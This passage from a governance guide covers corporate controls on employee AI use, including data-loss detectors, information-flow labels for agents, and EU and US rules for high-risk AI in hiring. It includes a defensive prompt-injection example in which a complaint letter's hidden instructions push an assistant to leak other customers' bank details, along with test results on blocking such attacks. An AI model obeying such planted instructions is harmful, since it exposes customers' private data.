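The same detector's alerts are much more likely to be correct where sensitive data is common. In a team where 10% of prompts are sensitive, 1,000 prompts would produce 95 true alerts and 18 false ones, so 84% of alerts would be correct. In a team where only one prompt in 1,000 is sensitive, fewer than 5% would be. This is a good reason to limit a rule to the people who handle the data, as Microsoft does in its finance example. It also helps to adjust the rule for the destination. The firm allows confidential letters in its own chatbot, so the detector there only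 needs to look for restricted data, such as medical records.

A firm can learn very little from the number of alerts alone. One Australian infrastructure operator told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that its data loss prevention software had recorded more than 1,300 events in a month, which could mean over 1,000 leaks or a badly tuned rule.

### Warning or blocking

A DLP warning lets the person continue, sometimes after giving a reason, while a block stops everything the detector flags. At the hypothetical firm, blocking would stop 950 leaks a day, but also 1,980 legitimate prompts. Each employee would be wrongly stopped about once a week, and could use an AI tool on their phone instead.

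Warnings cost less, but they only work if people heed them, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covered more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. People clicked through fewer than 10% of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about security certificates. Certificate warnings often came from harmless mistakes in a site's set-up, which may have taught people to ignore them. The two browsers also designed their warnings differently.

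The nearest figure for AI tools comes from Anthropic, which reports that users of its coding tool approve about 93% of its permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate (cited in Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026, *Flowsh*). Most of those requests were probably reasonable, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

The invented firm can work out what override rate would be worrying. Someone who judged every alert perfectly would override the 1,980 false ones, or 68% of the total. If staff overrode 93%, they would heed only about 205 alerts a day, and at least 745 of the 950 flagged leaks would still go ahead even if every heeded alert were a real leak.

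A sensible compromise is to block a transfer when the pattern is reliable and the harm severe, such as medical record numbers going to a personal account, and to show a warning in other cases. The warning should say which approved tool may receive the data. The handler with the customer list, for example, has a legitimate task and could move it to the company chatbot with one click. Before turning on a rule, the firm should run it in simulation, as Microsoft does in its example, and read a sample of the alerts it would have sent.

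Several of the Australian organisations preferred monitoring and talking to people over blocking. At least one used splash screens that warned staff not to share sensitive data, but Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues report no figures on whether the screens changed what people did.

### Labels that travel with the data

A detector that checks prompts is of little use with an AI agent, which may read a hundred files and send something out without its user typing any of it. One method for this case, information-flow control, attaches labels to every piece of data. The labels carry over to anything the agent makes from that data and limit what the agent may then do.

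*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the two labels usually attached to data, one for who may read it and one for whether it came from a trusted source. When an agent combines two documents, only people who could read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either document was. The agent may send data out if every recipient is allowed to read it, or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it.

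Take the complaint with hidden instructions to add other customers' bank details to the reply. The letter is untrusted because anyone could have written it. The complaints team and customer A may read A's file, and the team and customer B may read B's. If the assistant reads both, only the team may read what it writes next:

{team, A} ∩ {team, B} = {team}

The reply to A is therefore held until a person approves it. The control does not depend on detecting the attack. If the assistant had read only A's letter and file, the reply would have gone out without approval.

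Kim and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built Flowsh to apply these rules to agents that run commands on a computer. They tested it three times on each of 17 office tasks, such as managing email and finding related work, and compared it with an agent that had no limits on what it could reach.

| Condition | Measure | No limits | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves risky actions | Tasks completed | 49 of 51 | 45 of 51 |
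| A person approves risky actions | Requests per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Nobody is available to approve | Tasks completed | 48 of 51 | 30 of 51 |
| Nobody is available to approve | Attacks that succeeded | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |

The protection lowered the share of tasks completed by about eight percentage points when a person was available to give approval, and by 35 points when no one was. With a person available, it also cut interruptions by more than four-fifths. When nobody could approve, Flowsh finished all 18 runs that used only trusted data but only 6 of the 27 that mixed untrusted and confidential data. Handling complaints involves that mix, so the invented firm's assistant would need a person available.

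The test conditions were easier for the method than those in an office would be. A program stood in for the person and always made the right decision, and the researchers set the labels to suit each task. In a firm, many files would have no label. Flowsh gives these files a default label, which in Kim and colleagues' example configuration marks them as untrusted and readable only by the user. That is safe, but it would stop the agent more often. The attack figures for the unprotected agent deliberately assume a worst case, in which an attacker controls the model completely once it has read the malicious text.

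Labels also spread from one piece of work to the next, which security researchers call label creep. An assistant that reads one confidential letter in the morning may treat everything it writes that day as confidential, even a note about opening hours. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents that share work. Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents reduced it, and so did using more agents. But more agents need more links, and the firm has to monitor each one. If every agent is linked to every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. No arrangement removed label creep altogether, so the researchers conclude that systems also need a safe way to lower labels. Their simulation used no real model, so it shows how labels spread but not how much work a real office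 would lose.

### What gets past the controls

Personal devices are the largest gap. Microsoft's controls work on laptops that the firm has enrolled, and none of the four controls would detect a handler typing a customer's details into a personal phone.

Detectors that look for patterns miss sensitive information that has been reworded. "The dentist in Leeds who is suing us over the March refund" contains no account number but may identify one person. These detectors can also miss valuable business data with no fixed format, such as engineering drawings and draft regulatory submissions. The Australian operators found staff putting both into public tools, and some leaders worried less about this material because it held no customer data.

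Microsoft's software can read text in images only if the firm turns on character recognition. It can't stop someone from photographing the screen, which one Australian leader mentioned as an easy workaround.

Some harm involves no data leak. A handler may ask the approved chatbot about a legal deadline, using only public information, and miss the deadline because the answer was wrong. A recruiter may give job applications to an approved tool that ranks women lower. Bello and Hastings note that technical controls of this kind prevent data from leaving but don't prevent fabricated output.

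### Why purpose comes back

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information at Cornell Tech, gives a reason to doubt that data-flow control can fully achieve its aim of working regardless of the task. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy is the flow of information according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than secrecy or control over one's data. For example, patients expect a doctor to tell a specialist about their illness but not to tell their employer.

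On this account, judging an information flow requires knowing who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. A table of data classes and tools records only the kind of information and one recipient, the tool.

Suppose a customer mentions in a complaint letter that she has lost her job. A complaint handler gives the letter to the company chatbot to draft a reply. Later, a colleague in sales gives the chatbot the same letter to decide which customers should lose their credit. Both uses involve the same class of data and the same tool, so controls that check only those two things allow both. The customer shared the information to explain her complaint, but the second use could lead the company to withdraw her credit.

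In the Australian interviews, one leader described a similar case, in which AI analysis could reveal a colleague's pay although nobody had opened a file they weren't allowed to see. Kolluri and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with agents. They let a user permanently mark untrusted data as trusted, but not mark private data as public, because whether that is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

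Contextual integrity also has weaknesses as a guide. Few customers have settled expectations about chatbots, and a committee can't examine the context of 100,000 prompts a day. Nissenbaum treats a break with existing norms as a warning sign, but the break may be justified if the new data flow serves the setting's aims better, and somebody still has to judge whether it does.

A firm can build part of it into the rules by recording why it holds each large set of data. The University of Saskatchewan's *Data Handling Guidelines for AI* tell staff to use data for the purposes for which the university collected it, and set out which tools suit which data. EU and UK law has a similar principle, called purpose limitation. The invented firm could label complaint letters "confidential, for handling complaints" and require staff to ask before using them for anything else. Those other uses would again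 need individual approval, but the complaint handler could still summarise, translate and draft without asking.

### Watching staff within the law

A log of prompts is personal data about the employees who wrote them. It may show that someone asked about sick pay or looked for another job. In the EU and the UK, an employer must have a lawful basis for collecting this data, tell staff what it monitors and why, and collect only what the purpose requires. Consent is usually a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so most employers rely on their legitimate interests instead. If monitoring is likely to create a high risk for staff, the employer must first complete a written data protection impact assessment.

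The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), in the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments also bind the UK. A Romanian company recorded an engineer's private messages on an account he had opened for work, then dismissed him. The court found that Romania's courts hadn't protected his right to a private life. They should have asked whether he knew in advance that the company might read his messages, how far the monitoring went, whether the company had a good reason, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. An employer that forbids private use of its systems can therefore still break the law by how it monitors employees.

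In Germany, a works council elected by employees must agree to technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. Under the UK data protection regulator's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, employers should choose the least intrusive method that achieves their aim. Separate UK interception rules affect web gateways, because they allow businesses to read traffic on their own systems only for listed purposes and after reasonable efforts to inform users.

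These duties affect ordinary settings. One Microsoft setting records activity on every Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF and CSV file, even on devices that no policy covers. The records can include the user, the file name and the device. Turning it off limits the records to events that match a rule, which is easier to justify. Because of the base-rate problem, two out of three alerts at the invented firm would show a reviewer the prompt of somebody who had done nothing wrong. The reviewer should therefore see only the matched words at first, without a name, and open the rest if the match looks real.

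The firm should also promise not to use the logs to judge performance, and keep them for a short fixed period.

### Signs that data-flow control is failing

Unlabelled data is the easiest failure to measure, because the firm can calculate the share of last month's new files that have no label or only the default one. It should also check whether staff mark nearly everything as confidential. If they do, they are choosing whatever label avoids trouble, and rules based on that label will interrupt harmless work.

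People's responses can show that they are ignoring alerts. At the invented firm, an override rate well above 68% means that staff are dismissing alerts about real leaks along with false alarms. Other signs are that people dismiss alerts within a second, or that dozens of them type the same reason, such as "business need". The security team may be ignoring alerts as well, so the firm should track how many the team closes without opening.

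Once a month, a security officer can test the controls by pasting an invented customer list into a personal AI account on a company laptop, then a reworded version, then a screenshot. If the original list gets through, the controls aren't working. The other two will probably get through even if they are, and the firm's managers should know that before they tell customers their data can't leave.

DLP events also fall when use moves off company devices, as it can after a ban. Suppose sensitive pastes in the complaints team drop from 40 a week to 5 after the firm starts blocking them. If prompts to the company chatbot rise by about as much, the handlers have moved to the approved tool. If those prompts stay level and the team answers as many letters as before, the handlers have probably moved to their phones.

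## Keeping individual review for high-stakes uses

Limits on functions and data don't take purpose into account, so a recruiter can still use the approved chatbot to rank job applicants. The committee therefore still has to approve some uses one at a time, and somebody has to notice when such a use starts in a tool that everyone is already allowed to use.

### Which uses the committee should still see

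High-stakes uses materially affect a person's rights, safety, job, money or access to services. They justify individual review mainly because their mistakes can harm people who have no chance to catch them. A handler who gets a bad translation can often notice and ask again. But if a chatbot leaves an applicant's best qualification out of a summary, the applicant never sees the summary and the recruiter doesn't know anything is missing.

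The conditions also have to fit the decision. To check a ranking of applicants, the firm could rank the same 100 CVs twice, changing only the names, and count how many applicants change position. To check advice on credit, it would compare the advice with what past borrowers repaid. The grid of functions and data classes doesn't provide for tests like these.

Banning AI from high-stakes decisions would stop useful work around them, though it would be simpler than reviewing each use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that flags discriminatory wording in job adverts falls outside the EU's list of high-risk uses, and a tool that only schedules interviews is exempt.

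People may disagree about what "materially" means, so the committee should settle the common cases in advance. It could decide, for example, that refunds above a certain sum count as high-stakes.

### How the EU decides what is high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by what they are for. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services such as credit, and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. The list is exhaustive and doesn't include tools like the one that helps the invented firm decide refunds, even though a wrong refusal costs a customer money. The firm's own list of high-stakes uses should therefore be longer than the law's.

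High-risk systems are legal but carry duties, most of which fall on the provider. The provider is normally the company that develops and sells the system, and it has to manage the system's risks, test it and document how it works. An organisation that uses the system, called a deployer, has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it. An employer is usually a deployer, but under Article 25 of the Act it can take on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk.

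The rules for Annex III purposes apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. EU lawmakers postponed the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. Only one of those standards had come out by October 2026.

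Employers already face limits under EU data protection law, which restricts significant decisions about people based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

### Who decides what a chatbot is for

The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the *provider* intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. This definition works for a CV-sorting program, which vendors sell for that purpose, but less well for a chatbot, which they sell for almost anything.

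Some lawyers conclude that a chatbot has no high-risk purpose until a user gives it one. On that reading, the invented firm would become a provider when its recruiters started ranking applicants. The European Commission reads the Act differently in its draft. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses and it is high-risk from the start. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

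The table shows who would carry the provider's duties if the firm's recruiters ranked applicants with the chatbot.

| How the vendor presents the chatbot | If the user sets the purpose | Under the Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| For any task, without limits | The firm | The vendor |
| Its terms exclude hiring, but its sales examples include it | The firm | The vendor |
| All its documents clearly exclude hiring | The firm | The firm |

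The Commission's reading fits the words "intended by the provider" better, and it stops a vendor from advertising a chatbot to recruiters while leaving the legal duties to its customers. But taken literally, it would make a broadly marketed chatbot high-risk even for an employer that uses it only for newsletters. The Commission also relies partly on whether high-risk uses are "reasonably foreseeable", although the Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose. And vendors can easily respond by writing an exclusion of high-risk uses into every document, which would move the duties back to employers.

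The draft came out on 19 May 2026. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version had appeared by early December. Even the final text won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it, according to its *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

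The invented firm can decide which uses to review without waiting for the answer, since ranking applicants is high-risk on both readings and only the division of duties changes. Its lawyers should save the vendor's usage policy, instructions and sales pages on the day of each approval, because the division may depend on them and vendors rewrite them often. If the committee wants AI ranking, it would do better to buy a product sold for that purpose, because that product's vendor takes on the provider's duties on either reading.

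### "A person makes the final decision"

In the EU, having a person make the final decision doesn't change whether an AI system is classified as high-risk, though people proposing high-stakes uses often cite it as a defense. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and that the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

The Act does exempt an Annex III system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. A tool that recommends an outcome in an individual case doesn't count as preparing for the assessment. A provider also can't exempt a tool that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as their likely performance at work. Splitting the job among several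 linked tools or AI agents doesn't make it exempt, because the Commission judges the combination as a whole.

### The US federal test

US federal agencies use a test in which the human role matters much more. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a use is "high-impact" if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's civil rights, health, or access to credit or a job. OMB presumes that certain uses, including pre-employment screening, are high-impact, and an agency that disagrees must explain why in writing. Agencies must report whether they have tested each deployed high-impact use, assessed its impact, arranged an independent review, set up monitoring and given people a way to appeal.

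High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, or 445 entries. Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, and Government Executive (2026) lists summarising clinical data among its examples. OMB's list of everyday uses includes summarising a long report, so summarising can be high-impact or everyday depending on what the summary is for. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not, about one for every four that kept the label.

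In 2024 the Biden administration's test was whether AI "controlled or significantly influenced" an outcome, and 16.5% of entries met it. The share fell to 12% in 2025, but this exaggerates the effect of the new wording, because NASA added many research uses and hardly any of them are high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%. Brookings provides better evidence by tracing uses from one year to the next. Of the 207 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 32 were no longer high-impact in 2025. For more than half of those 32, agencies said that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the 32 include a tool for sorting threats reported to FBI field offices.

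Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, pointed out that high-impact systems usually inform a person's decision, which makes it hard to say what the principal basis for that decision was. She thinks the current wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole, and that it would be easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

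The argument for a narrow test is that it reduces delay. When the White House (2025) announced the rules, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed agencies' slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated procurement. Friedler's question would also cover a great many uses, since a search engine or a spelling checker is part of many decisions.

A small increase in the share of high-stakes proposals could overwhelm the invented firm's committee. If 12% of the firm's 500 yearly proposals were high-stakes, the committee would have five a month, and if each took three times as long as an ordinary proposal, they would use 15 of its 20 monthly slots. At the 2024 share of 16.5%, they would need nearly 21, and the queue would never clear. The real share is probably lower at a firm that doesn't run hospitals or prisons, and the committee can review several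 teams' identical uses together. But if it defines high-stakes broadly and doesn't add time for reviews, the original backlog will return.

### HR and the approved chatbot

In March, a recruiter at the invented firm asks the approved chatbot to write a job advert for complaint handlers. In April, the recruiter uploads the CVs from 300 applications and asks for summaries. In May, with another vacancy to fill, the recruiter asks the chatbot to rank the applicants. All three steps use the function for answering from uploaded or typed text, and none breaks a rule in the grid.

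The federal column below follows *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo from OPM, the US government's personnel office, that gives OPM's own reading of OMB's test. The EU column assumes a system built specifically for each step, as in the Commission's examples.

| Step | Under the EU draft | Under the federal test | Who is placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
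| Write the advert | Exempt if the recruiter supplied the tasks and qualifications, high-risk if the chatbot chose the qualifications | Not high-impact if a responsible person checks and adopts the draft, high-impact if they adopt it without a substantive, documented review | The hiring manager, who knows what the job needs |
| Summarise the CVs | Exempt if the chatbot only reorganises facts, high-risk if it judges how well people fit the job | Presumed high-impact, unless the official decides from the applications themselves | The recruiter |
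| Rank the applicants | High-risk | Presumed high-impact, unless each score traces to agreed criteria and the official checks it | The head of recruitment, from how fast people get rejections |

A high-stakes use can need review earlier than expected. A recruiter who types "write an advert for a complaint handler" lets the chatbot decide whether the job needs a degree, and a degree requirement excludes people before anyone has applied. The European Commission notes that requirements drawn from biased data, such as past recruitment patterns, can disadvantage some groups.

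At the second step, the wording of the request matters. "List each applicant's jobs and dates" reorganises facts, while "Summarise how well each applicant meets our criteria" produces an evaluation that can determine who makes the shortlist. A busy recruiter could move from the first request to the second in the same conversation.

The federal exemption for summaries depends on a person still reading the applications, which removes the time savings the summaries were meant to provide. Reading 300 applications at four minutes each takes 20 hours, while reading 300 summaries at half a minute each takes two and a half. A recruiter who reads only the summaries saves 17.5 hours, but the AI's output is then the principal basis for the decision. OPM tells agencies to look at what actually justifies a decision, and to treat the use as high-impact if officials approve the AI's output without independently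 checking the record.

Ranking has the same problem, but worse. A recruiter who carefully reads the top 20 of 300 applications judges those 20 individually, but nobody reads the other 280, so the ranking alone determines their outcome.

The firm should require review before anyone asks the chatbot to suggest qualifications for a job or gives it applicants' CVs. The committee can approve one method for all the firm's recruiters instead of reviewing each vacancy. It might allow summaries if the recruiter sets the criteria, each statement points to a passage in the CV, and a person reads an application before rejecting it. It should not allow the general chatbot to rank applicants, because the chatbot may order them differently each time and can't reliably show how it reached a ranking.

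### Noticing a change of purpose

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration by staff | Planned changes, from people who know the rule | Gradual changes, and people who would rather not say |
| A notice in the tool | A change at the moment it happens | Personal accounts, and people who click through |
| Training for roles such as HR and credit | Changes by people who didn't know where the line was | People who know the line and are in a hurry |
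| Sampled logs | Uses that nobody declared | Personal accounts, and rare uses in a large sample |
| Look-back reviews | Slow changes in an approved use | Uses that never had an approval |

A declaration has to be much shorter than a proposal. The employee could state what the decision is, what the chatbot contributes and who checks it, and the analyst could reply within two days with an approved method or a date for review.

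A notice can prompt the same declaration. When a recruiter uploads several CVs, software that recognises them could display a question about whether the AI's answer will affect who gets an interview. People stop reading notices they see often, so the firm should show this one only to staff who handle applications, and only once per vacancy.

Training works best with examples from the job. Recruiters could sort 20 real requests by whether they need review, and credit staff could do the same with requests about customers. The requests that staff disagree about will show the committee where its definition is unclear.

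Sampling logs takes some arithmetic. If 100 people in HR each send 10 prompts a day, the team sends about 20,000 a month. Suppose 100 of those, or 0.5%, ask the chatbot to judge applicants. A reviewer who reads 50 random prompts has this chance of finding at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

A 95% chance would take about 600 prompts. If the reviewer drew them from all of the firm's two million prompts, the chance would be only 3%. The firm should therefore sample by role or pick out conversations with several CVs attached, and it should first tell staff that it does this and why.

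OPM's model wording adds a useful trigger for look-backs, committing an agency to revisit a decision when an audit shows that the promised human checks aren't happening. OPM also warns about analysis that is later applied to a different target. A study of which interview questions predict good hires affects nobody in particular, but if a manager uses it to assess one applicant, that new use needs its own assessment.

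EU law will similarly require certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, and to update the assessment if relevant details change. This duty also starts on 2 December 2027, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The duty mainly covers public services, credit scoring, and life and health insurance, but the invented firm could use the template for hiring too.

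### Starting from decisions instead of tools

Except for sampled logs, these methods depend on staff to notice that a use has changed and admit it. The approval procedure also depended on staff coming forward, and thousands didn't.

The firm can avoid much of the problem by starting from its own decisions. It can't list everything people do with a chatbot, but it can list the kinds of decision it makes that seriously affect someone, such as hiring, dismissal, pay, credit limits and large refunds. There may be 40. Each already has an owner, because someone has to sign off on it. Twice a year, an analyst can ask each owner to go through the last five cases and show what the decision was based on. At an hour per visit, this takes 80 hours a year, and it doesn't rely on anyone volunteering information.

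The analyst can then check the answers against company records, even when the AI ran on somebody's phone. The recruitment system stores the time of every rejection. If a recruiter opened 300 applications on Monday morning and rejected 280 by lunchtime, the recruiter can't have spent four minutes reading each one. The recruiter may have used a simple filter, such as rejecting applicants without a work permit, but the analyst can now ask how the rejections were made so quickly.

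This works less well for judgements that leave little trace. A manager choosing which of two people to make redundant can describe both to a personal chatbot, and the file will contain only the manager's reasons. The European Commission counts AI used to make decisions about dismissal or promotion as high-risk, but no method in the table would detect this use. The firm can make it less likely by telling managers that the rule covers advice from AI as well as automatic decisions, and by giving them a person to consult.

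Staff also need a reason to declare a use, so the firm should make the same promises as in an amnesty and pause the use for no more than two weeks while it decides. If declaring a use usually means a three-month wait, recruiters who use AI to rank candidates will learn to say they are only summarizing applications.

### When the register has no high-stakes entries

An employer of 10,000 hires, promotes and dismisses people every month. If its register lists no high-stakes uses, the committee shouldn't report this as good news until someone has asked the recruiters whether they use AI. An anonymous survey of the HR team is a quick way to check. The federal inventory shows the same pattern on a larger scale. The health department has the longest list of AI uses of any agency, but only a very small part of it is high-impact, which FedScoop found surprising given the department's public health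 mission.

Another warning sign is a register in which every doubtful use is exempt from review because a person makes the final decision. The firm can test whether this is true in hiring by taking chatbot summaries from a closed vacancy, altering a few to leave out a required qualification that the applicant has, and giving them to recruiters together with the CVs. Recruiters who check the CVs will find the errors. If they reject the altered applicants, the chatbot's summaries are determining the outcome.

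Labels that change just before a deadline are also worth checking. Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make high-impact uses comply with OMB's safeguards or stop them. Several changed their inventories around that date, and some removed the high-impact label. An agency may have had good reasons, but a committee should ask for the evidence behind any downgrade made that month.

Finally, a use can be labeled correctly without being properly reviewed. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information on how agencies manage the risks. At the invented firm, an auditor could pick five high-stakes approvals and ask to see the test results. If the owners can produce only the completed forms, the committee approved the uses based on their descriptions, without checking whether they work.
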